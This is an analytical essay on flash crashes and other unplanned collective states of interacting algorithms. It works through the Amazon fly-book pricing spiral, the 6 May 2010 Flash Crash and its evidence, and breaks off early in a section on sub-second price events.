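# Flash Crashes and Other Unplanned Collective States of Interacting Algorithms

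## What it means for algorithms to produce a state nobody built in

A flash crash is a steep fall in a market price followed by a quick and largely complete recovery, within seconds to minutes. It is the best-known example of a wider class of events in which computer programs react to one another faster than people can follow and push the system they share into a state that nobody designed into any of them. Most of the good evidence comes from financial markets, because programs do much of the trading there and exchanges keep detailed records of it. In *Human-machine social systems*, a review of research on mixed groups of people and machines, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) point out that even simple, unintelligent programs can produce outcomes nobody intended when there are many of them and they depend on one another.

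Sometimes two are enough.

### Two booksellers and a book about flies

In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the evolutionary biologist Michael Eisen describes how a colleague in his lab went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's out-of-print 1992 developmental biology text. Amazon listed fifteen used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones, starting at $1,730,045.91 plus shipping. Eisen thought it was a joke. When he reloaded the page the next day, both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million, and he started to follow the prices.

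The two sellers were profnath and bordeebook. Once a day profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. The first rule makes profnath the cheapest seller by a small margin ($9.98 against $10.00, for example). The second looks odd, because it guarantees that a cheaper copy is always available. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book. It had a far longer record of satisfied customers, so it could hope that some buyers would pay extra, and it needed a higher price to cover buying profnath's copy if an order came in.

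Put the two rules together and the arithmetic is short. If bordeebook's price at the start of a round is *p*, profnath's becomes 0.9983*p*, and bordeebook's next price is 1.270589 × 0.9983*p*, or about 1.2684*p*. Every round therefore adds 26.8 percent, and after *n* rounds a starting price *p*₀ has become

*p*ₙ = *p*₀ × 1.2684ⁿ

Nobody recorded the price at which the spiral began. If it began at $100 and grew by a factor of 1.2684 each round, the price would have reached $1,078 after ten rounds, about $11,600 after twenty and about $125,000 after thirty. It peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April 2011. Reaching that peak from $100 would have taken about 52 rounds, or seven and a half weeks at one round a day.

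The recorded prices fit the formula closely. On the first day the cheaper copy cost $1,730,045.91, so the more expensive one cost about $2,198,177. Ten rounds of growth at the same rate bring the higher price to within $50 of the recorded peak, and Eisen watched from 8 to 18 April, according to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011). *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) gives a different undercutting factor, 0.9963, and hence growth of 26.59 percent. But Eisen saw the two prices within $5,000 of each other at nearly $2.8 million, and of the two factors only 0.9983 allows a gap that small.

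On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed. Bordeebook's program carried on as before and arrived at $134.97.

The case is useful because the growth of 26.8 percent a round appears in neither program. Against a competitor with a fixed price, profnath's rule settles just below that price. Against a competitor with the same rule, both prices sink by about a third of a percent a round and halve in roughly 200 rounds. Bordeebook's rule, against a fixed price, gives a steady markup of 27 percent. Prices explode when the two sellers' rules respond to each other. Whether prices rise, fall or stand still depends on the pair, because it depends on whether the product of the two factors is above, below or exactly 1.

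### Emergence and ordinary bugs

An agent is any participant, human or program, that acts on what it observes. An emergent collective state is a pattern of the whole system that arises from the agents' interaction and that no agent's own rules contain. The booksellers' spiral is a small example.

Software engineers encountered a purer example decades earlier. Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues, in *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, describe a seat reservation system with two types of program. Type A programs first lock the money record, so that no other program can alter it, and then lock the seat record. Type B programs take the same locks in the opposite order. Any number of programs of a single type can run together forever without trouble. When the two types run together, sooner or later an A program locks the money record and waits for the seat record while a B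 program locks the seat record and waits for the money record, so neither can ever continue. Engineers call this a deadlock, and they could not explain it for some years after computers began to run several programs at once. Inspecting the programs one at a time would not have helped, since each runs flawlessly alone.

By contrast, the trading firm Knight Capital's loss on 1 August 2012 came from a plain fault. According to Chiodo and Müller, a technician failed to copy new code to a server, which then kept repeating orders that had already gone through, and the firm lost $460 million in 45 minutes. They class this too as a collision between algorithms, but the error was in one firm's installation, and testing that installation with no other trader present could have exposed it.

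An upper limit on the price, which Eisen calls a "sanity check", would have stopped the spiral if either bookseller's program had included one. Its absence could be called a bug, but it seems better to count it as a missing safeguard, because a missing limit does not itself move the price, and either program could have run for years without one next to a different competitor. The distinction matters in testing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns that a system evaluated in isolation may work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm globally.

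Researchers agree less on whether surprise belongs in the definition. In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, Mogul defines emergent behaviour as behaviour that people cannot easily predict from the components. In *Emergent Misbehavior*, the computer scientist John Rushby asks whether such failures are emergent or "just unexpected", and answers that they are probably the latter. Kopetz and colleagues call a phenomenon emergent if explaining it takes concepts that do not apply to the parts in isolation, whether or not anyone expected it. "Waiting for each other" is such a concept, because it requires at least two programs. Like theirs, the definition above leaves out surprise, because if emergent states were unpredictable by definition, no crash could count as evidence on whether people can predict them.

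### How an order book turns a sale into a price

Amazon's sellers set their own prices, but nobody sets the price directly on an exchange. To understand how programs can move a price there, you need to know what a price on an exchange represents.

Most electronic exchanges keep an order book for each share, which lists all standing offers to buy (bids) and sell (asks). These offers are limit orders, which are instructions to trade a certain number of shares at a certain price or better. The highest bid is always lower than the lowest ask, because otherwise the exchange's computer would have matched the two and removed them. A market order has no price limit. It trades at once with the best offer on the other side, then with the next best, and so on until it is filled. The price shown on news screens is usually that of the latest trade, so it depends on how far down the list the latest order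 went.

How far the price moves depends on liquidity, the amount that people can trade quickly without moving the price much. Market makers provide much of this liquidity. They are traders who post a bid and an ask at the same time and earn the difference. They don't need an opinion on what a company is worth, but they do need to be fast, because a market maker whose bid is still $50.00 when the price elsewhere has dropped to $49.90 will buy at a loss from whoever gets there first. Much of the business has therefore gone to high-frequency trading, which is automated trading with very short holding times and reactions in milliseconds or less. These programs can cancel bids as quickly as they place them. When prices start jumping, each market maker has good reason to cancel or lower its bids, and liquidity that was there a second ago disappears.

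Suppose a trader places a market order to sell 10,000 shares of a hypothetical stock that trades at about $50, making the order worth about $500,000. The table lists the five highest bids on a calm day, when the order book is deep, and after several market makers have withdrawn.

| Level | Deep book: bid | Shares bid for | Shares sold | Thin book: bid | Shares bid for | Shares sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
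| 1 | $50.00 | 6,000 | 6,000 | $50.00 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | $49.99 | 8,000 | 4,000 | $49.95 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | $49.98 | 9,000 | 0 | $49.80 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 4 | $49.97 | 10,000 | 0 | $49.40 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 | $49.96 | 12,000 | 0 | $48.50 | 6,000 | 5,000 |

In the deep book, the order takes all the bids for 6,000 shares at $50.00 and half of those at $49.99. The last trade is one cent below the first, and the seller receives $499,960. In the thin book, the first four levels absorb only 5,000 shares, and the other 5,000 sell at $48.50. The price has fallen by $1.50, or 3 percent, which is 150 times as far as in the deep book. The seller still receives $490,950, so a sale that moved the market price by 3 percent cost the seller less than 2 percent of the sale's value.

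A limit order with a lowest price of $49.80 would have sold 3,000 shares through the first three levels and left the other 7,000 in the book as an ask at $49.80.

The example so far has only one active agent. A second could be a program, owned by somebody else, that sells 5,000 shares whenever the price has dropped by 2 percent. In the deep book, nothing happens. In the thin book, the drop triggers the program, which sends its order into a book whose first five levels hold bids for only 1,000 shares. The price falls further, which may trigger the next program. People call such a move endogenous, meaning that the system's own feedback produces it and no outside news is needed. If the market makers return within a minute and post bids near $50 again, the next trades take place near $50, and the chart has the shape of a flash crash. Every program has done what its owner wanted, and the company's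 prospects have not changed.

Hammond and colleagues mention military conflicts and ecological disasters that also grew out of feedback loops, but say speed distinguishes flash crashes, because competition forces traders to use programs much faster than the people who supervise them. On ordinary days, the effect may well be good. In their survey of the research, Tsvetkova and colleagues associate high-frequency trading with better liquidity and more accurate prices, but also with sudden spikes and crashes. The thin-book example suggests why these benefits and harms go together, since fast programs that supply liquidity can withdraw it just as quickly.

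Programs can also move a price together without a chain reaction. Chiodo and Müller imagine electricity companies that each look for the cheapest time of night to switch on their customers' car chargers and appliances. Each company's calculation is sensible, but they all choose two in the morning, and demand surges and strains the grid in a way none of them planned. This can happen without the companies' programs responding to one another, as long as they use the same signal and the same method. A market in which many programs sell on the same indicator has the same weakness.

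### Three ways to be unpredictable

People who call a crash unpredictable may mean different things, and evidence that it was unpredictable in one sense is often not evidence that it was unpredictable in another.

The most demanding meaning is that someone could know every rule and every starting position and still have to run the system to find out what it will do. The philosopher Mark Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* calls a property "weakly emergent" if it can be derived from the complete facts about the parts, but only by simulation. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One pattern of just five living cells, the R pentomino, throws off debris in all directions, and nobody could tell from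 the rules whether it would grow forever. Running it showed that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

Bedau insists that more computing power would not remove the obstacle, because even a calculator of unlimited speed, though it would get the answer sooner, would have to go through the same steps. Critics such as Wilson (2013), whose objection *Strengthening Weak Emergence* records, argue that the lack of a short derivation is a fact about what can be known and tells us nothing about the world itself. For markets, this dispute matters less than the fact that this kind of unpredictability can be tested for. It is absent if a formula gives the result without the intermediate steps. The booksellers' spiral has such a formula, so it is not emergent by Bedau's standard, although it meets the broader definition.

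A weaker and more common meaning is that nobody can predict when the state will occur or how large it will be. Once engineers understood deadlock, they could tell that two programs taking the same locks in opposite order might block each other, but not on which day. Kopetz and his colleagues hold that a deadlock is explainable but unpredictable even in theory, because when two programs request a lock at exactly the same instant, the hardware may grant it to either. That is true of a deadlock's timing but too strong a claim about deadlocks in general, which careful programmers prevent by having every program take its locks in the same order. Bedau illustrates the same distinction with a version of the Game of Life in which birth is slightly easier and survival slightly harder, so that each takes exactly two living neighbours. Almost every starting pattern then spreads over the grid as a chaotic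 slime. Anyone who has watched a few runs can confidently predict the slime, but finding its exact shape at step 500 still requires running all 500 steps.

The third meaning is that nobody foresaw that this kind of event could happen, as with the first deadlocks. Kopetz and colleagues note that people often find the laws behind an emergent phenomenon only afterwards, because only a very knowledgeable mind could list in advance everything that many parts might do together. This kind of surprise does not last, and whatever traders expected before the crash of 6 May 2010, they now know that flash crashes can happen.

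The price of the book about flies was predictable in all three respects to anyone who knew both sellers' rules. One multiplication shows that the price must explode, and the formula gives every later price to within a few dollars. Eisen was probably the first person to know both rules, since each seller had chosen one and could not see the other, but two days of looking at a web page were enough to learn them. The rules in a stock market are much harder to learn because they are trade secrets, there are a great many of them, and their owners keep changing them. Even so, a crash that outsiders could not predict because they lacked information is different from a crash that nobody could have predicted even with all the information.

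### What there is to test

Writers on these events tend to make three claims together, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that such states arise from interaction. To support this claim, a case has to rule out both outside news large enough to justify the move and a fault at a single firm, like the one at Knight Capital. The second is that nobody can predict these states. "Unpredictable" has more than one meaning, and the evidence in each case has to show which one applies.

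The third claim is that somebody could disturb such a system covertly and in a controlled way. A perturbation is a small change from outside, such as an added order, agent, delay or message. It is a covert controlled perturbation if the person making it intends to bring about a chosen collective outcome without being noticed. Eisen and his friends could predict other people's prices to the fifth significant digit, and almost at once they began to wonder how to exploit this. If both programs looked at the cheapest new copy on sale, as Chiodo and Müller read the rules, a third seller could have listed one at $30 without arousing suspicion. Within a day, profnath's price would have fallen from $23 million to $29.95 and bordeebook's to $38.05.

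This would have worked because the spiral was so easy to predict, which puts the second claim in some tension with the third. To steer a system to a chosen outcome, a manipulator has to know roughly how it will respond. If a market is unpredictable in the strict sense, a manipulator can perhaps set off a disturbance but can't choose its course. Both claims can hold only if some coarse feature of the response, such as its direction, remains predictable when the details do not. Knowing the direction may be enough for a trader who wants the price to fall for ten seconds.

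## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 percent in under five minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies, was about 1,000 points, or 9 percent, below the previous day's close. Some shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent, down from around $40 earlier that day.

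The standard account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Staff from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises American futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the share markets, spent almost five months reconstructing the events. Most of the argument since then has been about how much one large sale contributed to the crash.

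### From 2:32 to 3:08

The crash started in a futures contract, the E-mini. A future is an agreement to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now, and the E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The two sides settle the difference in cash, at $50 per index point, rather than delivering shares. With the index somewhat above 1,000, one contract was worth a little over $50,000. All E-minis trade in a single order book at CME Group, a Chicago exchange company, and their price usually moves slightly before share prices do.

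Traders were nervous well before the crash. The Greek debt crisis had led to violence in Athens the day before, and prices had been sliding since the morning. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, according to the CFTC and SEC staffs, the bids in the E-mini book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which the press soon identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The company wanted to protect itself against further falls in the shares it owned. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

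For about nine minutes there were enough buyers. Some were investors who meant to keep the contracts, and some were high-frequency traders, who built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Others were arbitrageurs, who buy something where it is cheap and sell its equivalent where it is more expensive. They bought E-minis and sold shares in the S&P 500 companies, or SPY, an exchange-traded fund that holds those shares. This spread the selling from Chicago to the share markets.

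Around 2:41 the high-frequency traders started to reduce their holdings and sold about 2,000 contracts in a few minutes. They were now competing for buyers with the fund's program, and the price fell by 3 percent in four minutes. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all trading, but their net holdings rose by only about 200. They were passing the same contracts back and forth among themselves, which the staffs compare to a game of hot potato. By 2:45:28 the price had fallen another 1.7 percent to 1,056 points, and the bids left in the book covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, worth about $55 million and less than 1 percent of the morning's depth.

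At that moment the exchange's computer paused trading for five seconds. Many traders leave stop orders with an exchange. These orders turn into ordinary sell orders once the price drops to a set level, much like the second program in the thin-book example. CME's software checks whether the stop orders about to be triggered would push the price by more than six points. If they would, it stops all trades but lets people add, change and cancel orders, and then reopens the market with an auction. When E-mini trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

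The worst minutes for individual shares came after that. Many firms had set their programs to stop trading after unusually large price moves so that a person could check what was happening, and several told the regulators' staffs that their programs had stopped at this point. Some firms later returned with lower bids, and others stayed out. Market makers in shares had to keep a bid in the book at all times, but many met this duty with a one-cent placeholder that was not meant to trade. Once the real bids were gone, sell orders from the public were filled at the placeholder prices. The E-mini market had no such duty, and no trades there took place at prices like these.

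Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. In slides for a public meeting that May, SEC and CFTC (2010) staff counted 326 affected securities, of which 227 were exchange-traded funds. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. By 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its price before the drop.

### A sale that sped up with the trading around it

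On an ordinary day, selling 9 percent of recent volume is a sensible rule because it keeps the seller small relative to everyone else and speeds up the sale only when the market is busy. But a market can be busy without any new buyers. If the program sells a contract to a fast trader, who sells it a second later to another, who sells it to a third, all three trades count toward volume. The program will therefore sell more in the next minute, even though nobody has decided to keep the contract.

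This feedback is easy to work out. Let *B* be the number of contracts that other people would trade each minute anyway, and let *m* be the number of trades that each contract from the program leads to, including the program's own. If *V*ₜ is the total volume in minute *t*, the program sells 0.09*V*ₜ₋₁ contracts in that minute, and

*V*ₜ = *B* + 0.09*m* × *V*ₜ₋₁

If 0.09*m* is less than 1, volume settles at *B*/(1 − 0.09*m*). If it is greater than 1, which happens when each contract changes hands more than about 11 times, volume keeps growing until the program has nothing left to sell. As with the two booksellers, the outcome depends on whether the product of two numbers set by different parties exceeds 1. The fund chose the 9 percent, and the fast traders' habits determine *m*.

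The table below shows how many contracts the program would sell per minute if other trading stayed at 15,000 contracts a minute, roughly the rate at 2:30.

| Minute | Each contract trades once | 5 times | 10 times | 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| 2 | 1,472 | 1,958 | 2,565 | 2,808 |
| 3 | 1,482 | 2,231 | 3,659 | 4,383 |
| 4 | 1,483 | 2,354 | 4,643 | 6,083 |
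| 5 | 1,483 | 2,409 | 5,528 | 7,920 |
| Settles at | 1,484 | 2,455 | 13,500 | never |

If buyers keep the contracts they buy, the program hardly speeds up. If fast traders trade each contract among themselves ten times, the program sells four times as much in the fifth minute as in the first, even though its instructions haven't changed and no new buyers have appeared.

The real figures go in the same direction. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), published four days after the crash, gives the number of E-minis traded in each five-minute period. The last two columns below are calculated from its totals.

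| Time | Contracts traded | Average per minute | 9 percent of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:30–2:35 | 73,880 | 14,776 | 1,330 |
| 2:35–2:40 | 161,723 | 32,345 | 2,911 |
| 2:40–2:45 | 247,653 | 49,531 | 4,458 |
| 2:45–2:50 | 276,094 | 55,219 | 4,970 |
| 2:50–2:55 | 205,188 | 41,038 | 3,693 |

If the program had sold exactly 9% of the previous minute's volume each minute, it would have sold about 37,700 contracts from 2:32 to 2:45. The staffs found that it had sold about 35,000 by then, so it roughly followed its rule. Its target rate more than tripled in ten minutes. The whole sale took about 19 minutes, but would have taken 56 at the initial rate of 1,330 contracts a minute.

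The feedback loop certainly existed, since it follows from the program's rule, but these totals can't show how much of the extra volume came from it, so its strength is a guess. For the program's own sales to explain the whole rise from 14,776 to 49,531 contracts a minute, each of its contracts would have had to change hands nearly eight times. That is conceivable, given how the fast traders behaved in the last seconds. However, falling prices also bring out sellers unconnected to the fund, whose trades would have sped up the program's selling too.

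CME Group capped a single E-mini order at 2,000 contracts, mainly to catch typing errors. The cap was of no use here, because a program can submit a few thousand contracts a minute as many small orders, each far below the limit.

### What sixteen accounts did

The hot-potato trading made high-frequency traders the obvious suspects. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) provides the most detailed evidence on them, using records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May that identify the accounts on both sides. Over 15,000 accounts traded in those four days. Since nobody in this market has an official role, the researchers sorted the accounts by how they traded.

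They first identified intermediaries, accounts that buy and sell all day without building up much of a position. An intermediary had to trade at least 10 contracts on one of the three days before the crash. Its end-of-day position had to average no more than 5 percent of its daily volume, and its position during the day could differ from that closing position by only about 0.5 percent of its volume. They called the 16 intermediaries with the most trades High Frequency Traders, and the rest, about 190 on a typical day, Market Makers. Accounts whose net purchases or net sales for a day were at least 15 percent of their trading volume were Fundamental Buyers or Fundamental Sellers. Very small accounts formed a separate class, and the rest were Opportunistic Traders, a group that probably includes many arbitrageurs.

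The sixteen accounts made up about 34 percent of all trading in the three days before the crash and 29 percent on the day, but their combined position never exceeded about 4,000 contracts. That of the Market Makers never exceeded 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, Fundamental Sellers sold about 30,000 contracts more than Fundamental Buyers bought, and Opportunistic Traders bought most of the excess. The intermediaries could not have absorbed more than a fraction of it without taking positions several times larger than any they had held all week.

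Kirilenko and colleagues then tested whether the intermediaries had changed their behaviour during the crash. For each second *t*, they estimated

Δ*y*ₜ = α + φΔ*y*ₜ₋₁ + δ*y*ₜ₋₁ + Σ β*ᵢ* (Δ*p*ₜ₋*ᵢ* / 0.25) + εₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the number of contracts that a class of traders holds, Δ*y*ₜ is the change in that number over the last second, and Δ*p*ₜ is the change in price. Dividing by 0.25 converts index points into ticks, the smallest possible price changes. The sum covers the current second and the twenty before it, and each β*ᵢ* is the number of contracts the class tends to add for each tick the price rose *i* seconds ago. The other terms account for the class's tendency to return to a small position, and εₜ is the part of Δ*y*ₜ that the equation doesn't explain.

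On the three earlier days, the Market Makers bought while the price was falling, as in textbook accounts of market making. The High Frequency Traders bought when the price was rising and sold when it was falling, and they continued to do so for about four seconds after a move. They were also unusually likely to buy the last contracts on offer at a given price just before the price rose, which is consistent with a strategy of trading against quotes that slower traders have not yet updated. Of the two groups, only the Market Makers changed their pattern during the crash.

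The paper's most interesting result is that the fast programs behaved the same way on 6 May as they had on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, when prices were no more volatile than usual. This does not rule out their contributing to the crash. A program that sells a few contracts for each tick down will sell far more when the price falls by over 200 ticks in under five minutes, so it could add to a crash without any change in the program. Someone testing one of the programs on that week's ordinary data would have found nothing wrong.

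In a May 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues write that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". They mean that these traders demanded immediate execution ahead of everyone else, which made prices worse for slower traders. In the abstract of the 2017 article, they make only the narrower claim that the high-frequency traders' trading pattern did not change. They also say that their regression cannot establish cause, because prices and positions affect each other within the same second.

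This paper and the regulators' report are not independent sources. All four of the paper's authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the regulators' staffs based their account of the E-mini partly on an early version of the paper.

### Was it the fund's sale?

Waddell & Reed argued that its sale was too small to matter. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* gives the company's figures of 75,000 contracts on a day when 5.7 million changed hands, or a little over 1 percent. The full day's volume is the wrong comparison because the program ran for only 19 minutes, during which it accounted for nearly 10 percent of the trading. More importantly, most of the rest of the volume came from traders buying and selling again without changing their position. A market has to find buyers for net selling rather than total volume, and the program's first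 35,000 contracts exceeded the whole imbalance of about 30,000 between long-term sellers and buyers.

Other critics doubted that the program had pushed the price at all. Euromoney's *Securities trading* quotes several market participants who rejected the regulators' explanation. The data company Nanex argued that the fund never placed an order that would execute at once against a waiting bid, and that its offers sat in the order book until somebody chose to buy. Menkveld and Yueshen examined the large seller's own trades and found that half of its orders were limit orders and half were market orders, which contradicts Nanex's claim. The split is not an exact measure of how aggressive the program was, because a limit order also executes at once if its price is low enough. Even a patient seller leaves fewer buyers for other sellers, though it uses them up more gently.

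The timing of the sales is a better reason to doubt that the fund alone caused the crash. Its program sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and the other 40,000 by 2:51, mostly while the price was going up. It sold about 2,700 contracts a minute during the fall and almost 6,700 a minute during the recovery. (The second rate is roughly 13 percent of the volume in those minutes, more than the 9 percent rule should allow, so the published figures aren't fully consistent.) If the fund's selling had been enough to bring the price down by itself, the price should have kept falling after 2:45, but buyers had returned and it rose.

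Some of this could be a delayed response to the low price. Investors who think a contract is worth 1,110 will want to buy it at 1,056, but some of them need a minute or two to notice and act. The fund would then have made its early sales before these buyers arrived and its later sales once they were there. In that case, the speed of the sale would have mattered more than its size.

CME Group went further than the other critics and saw no support for the idea that automated trading in its futures had caused the fall. It described the decline in its own market as orderly, suggested that high-frequency traders might even have held prices up, and blamed the trading of shares in many places under different rules. CME earns money from automated trading and wrote this within four days of the crash. Account data later confirmed one of its observations, that the most active traders had bought about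 as much as they sold. But the order book had lost 99 percent of its bids, which is hard to reconcile with an orderly decline.

Its explanation for the collapse of individual shares also only partly fits its own timestamps. When a share falls too fast, the New York Stock Exchange slows trading in it, and orders may then go to other exchanges with even fewer bids. The timing fits for Accenture, where the slowdown came at 2:46:10 and the one-cent trade at 2:47:54, and for Procter & Gamble, which hit its low of $39.37 about 80 seconds after its slowdown. But 3M reached its low at 2:45:47, almost five minutes before the exchange slowed its trading.

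### One index at two prices

*The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) focuses on the link between markets rather than on the seller. An E-mini and the right number of SPY shares are bets on the same 500 companies, so arbitrage should keep their prices nearly equal. When a large sale makes the E-mini slightly too cheap, arbitrageurs buy it and sell SPY, so buyers in both markets absorb the sale. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that this link may have broken down during the crash and the recovery. If it did, a seller of E-minis could no longer reach the buyers of SPY, and the same sale would have moved the E-mini's price much further.

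This account and the regulators' account, in which arbitrage spreads the trouble from futures to shares, can both be right about different minutes. While arbitrage works, it reduces the fall in one market by passing part of it on to the other. Once it stops, the market with the most sellers has to absorb the selling alone. On this reading, arbitrage was still working in the minutes after 2:32 and had stopped around the low. Arbitrageurs had good reason to hesitate by then, because a trader who has bought in one market and can't be sure of selling in the other is betting on the price.

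The trading volumes that CME published fit this sequence but can't prove it. After conversion to the same units, E-mini volume was 3.7 times SPY volume just after 2:30 and 4.2 times just before 2:45, so the two were still rising at nearly the same rate. The ratio then rose to 5.8, and to 7.7 between 2:50 and 2:55, as trading in SPY fell faster than trading in futures. SPY's price also recovered much less smoothly. But the link between the two markets may have failed for only seconds, which five-minute totals are far too coarse to show, and volume data can't show whether the prices diverged.

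If Menkveld and Yueshen are right, the crash was a product of interaction in another sense too. The price could have collapsed even if each of the two markets had enough buyers for its share of the selling, because the programs that connected them had stopped.

### What the records show and what people infer from them

The sell program's rule and rate of sale are known, as are the fast traders' tiny net purchases in the last seconds before the pause and the number of contracts left in the book. The spread to other markets is less certain. Kirilenko and colleagues could see Opportunistic Traders buying E-minis as the price fell, but their data covered just that contract, so they could only presume that the same traders were selling shares elsewhere.

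The evidence on why the bids vanished has a larger gap. The account data include completed trades but not cancelled orders, so they can't be used to identify who withdrew. For this, the regulators' staffs relied on the order book as a whole and on interviews with trading firms, which had an obvious interest in describing their programs' withdrawal as prudent. The high-frequency traders' sale of 2,000 contracts coincided with a steep fall in price, but so did the fund's selling and the loss of bids. How much each contributed to the fall is also a matter of judgement.

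None of these gaps much weakens the claim that the crash arose from interaction. News from Greece may explain why people were nervous all day, but it can't explain why the market should have been worth 5 percent less at 2:45 than at 2:41 and nearly its old value again at 3:08. No news could have made Accenture worth one cent. The fund's program followed its instructions, so there was no malfunction like the one at Knight Capital. The instructions lacked a price limit, but that was a missing safeguard, like the booksellers' missing "sanity check".

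The five-second pause is further evidence that the price did not fall because investors had decided American companies were worth less. If they had, a pause that brought no news and no new money should not have changed where the price was heading. The pause did give everyone time to post bids before any more sales could go through, and that was apparently enough to stop the fall. However, this happened only once, and the price had already fallen so far that it might have turned anyway.

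### Trigger and cause

In everyday speech, the fund's sale caused the crash because the crash followed it. The sale was the trigger, the event that set off the crash at that particular moment. An explanation also has to include the conditions that made the sale so dangerous, which were different on other days.

The best comparison is with an earlier sale by the same fund. In the year before the crash, there had been only two sales of at least 75,000 E-minis by one trader in a single day, and one of them was by this fund. According to the CFTC and SEC staffs, the fund used a mixture of manual trading and several programs that took account of price and time as well as volume, and it needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. No crash followed, so a sale of this size was not enough by itself to cause one. But on 6 May both the method of selling and the state of the market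 were different, and the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. A slower sale might have gone through without trouble even in that afternoon's thin market, or the same program might have done no harm on a calm morning.

It is also unclear whether the sale was necessary for the crash. Bids were already down by more than half at 2:30, so another large order might have set off a crash an hour later. US authorities later accused the London trader Navinder Sarao of adding to the imbalance that day with orders he meant to cancel. In *Crash Cart*, a statement made the day after the report came out, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said that "there was no one culprit", though he also described the sale as the moment at which markets "went into shock". Both remarks are reasonable. The crash would probably not have begun at 2:41 without a large seller in a hurry, but if the book had not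 been thin and fast traders had not been churning, the sale would probably have cost the fund a little money and had little wider effect.

The case gives less support to the claim that nobody can predict such states. Huang and Wang had already described this kind of event in a 2008 model, which Kirilenko and colleagues discuss. In the model, being present all the time costs market makers money, so they keep too little capacity for risk to absorb rare surges of selling. When a surge comes, the price has to drop a long way before anyone will buy, even without bad news. The model did not give a date, and nobody is known to have predicted the crash of 6 May. Some warning signs were visible that day, including the falling depth of the order book and, according to Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, an unusual pattern in the order flow in the preceding hours. The crash therefore supports the claim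 only for timing and size, and is no evidence that someone who knew every program's rules would have had to simulate the whole market to see the danger.

The day provides very little evidence about covert control. The fund set off a collective state from one account, with orders that looked like ordinary trading, so a small number of people can evidently start one without anyone noticing at first. But the fund did not intend to do this, and it sold nearly half of its contracts into the fall it was helping to cause. The clearest example of control was the pause, an overt perturbation with a chosen outcome. CME had written the rule in advance to stop chains of stop orders, the software applied it when the danger appeared, and the market moved as the exchange had hoped. Market-wide trading halts were not triggered, because the lowest threshold was a fall of 10 percent and the Dow fell only about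 9 percent. Regulators later introduced automatic halts for individual shares.

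## Thousands of crashes and spikes too fast for people, 2006 to 2011

The Flash Crash of 2010 lasted long enough for people to watch the price fall, switch off their programs and decide when to resume trading. Many other price moves end before anyone could notice them. An ultrafast extreme event is a large price move in one direction, up or down, that lasts less than about 1.5 seconds, whether or not the price then recovers.

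In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) found 18,520 crashes and spikes too fast for people to react to in share prices between January 2006 and February 2011. They concluded that on timescales shorter than about one second, the market becomes a different system, in which people no longer influence prices. If they are right, programs produce unplanned collective states many times a day. *Scientific Reports* published the study in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*.

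### Ten ticks, 0.8 percent, 1.5 seconds

Neil Johnson, a physicist at the University of Miami, worked with Eric Hunsader of Nanex, the data company that had disputed the regulators' account of the 2010 crash. Nanex records prices from several exchanges with time stamps in milliseconds. The researchers counted a crash whenever a share's price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up and fell by more than 0.8 percent in total, all in less than 1.5 seconds. A spike had to meet the same conditions upward.

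The total comes to about 14 events per trading day across all the shares. About ten times as many events lasted 100 to 200 milliseconds as lasted 900 to 1,000. On 4 November 2009 shares in the bond insurer Ambac fell by 14 percent in 25 milliseconds, in 20 downward ticks. On 1 October 2010 shares in Super Micro Computer rose by 26 percent in 25 milliseconds, in 31 upward ticks.

The percentages can mislead because they depend partly on the share's price. Ambac's 14 percent fall was a fall of 22 cents. Shares normally trade in steps of at least one cent, so ten ticks make at least ten cents, which is over 6 percent of a $1.57 share. For any share below $12.50, the ten-tick condition already implies a move of more than 0.8 percent.

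### Fitting a power law

Johnson and his colleagues base their main argument on the sizes of the events rather than their number. They compared the sizes with a power law, a rule under which events become rarer by the same factor each time their size doubles. As a formula,

P(size ≥ *x*) = (*x*/*x*₀)⁻ᵏ

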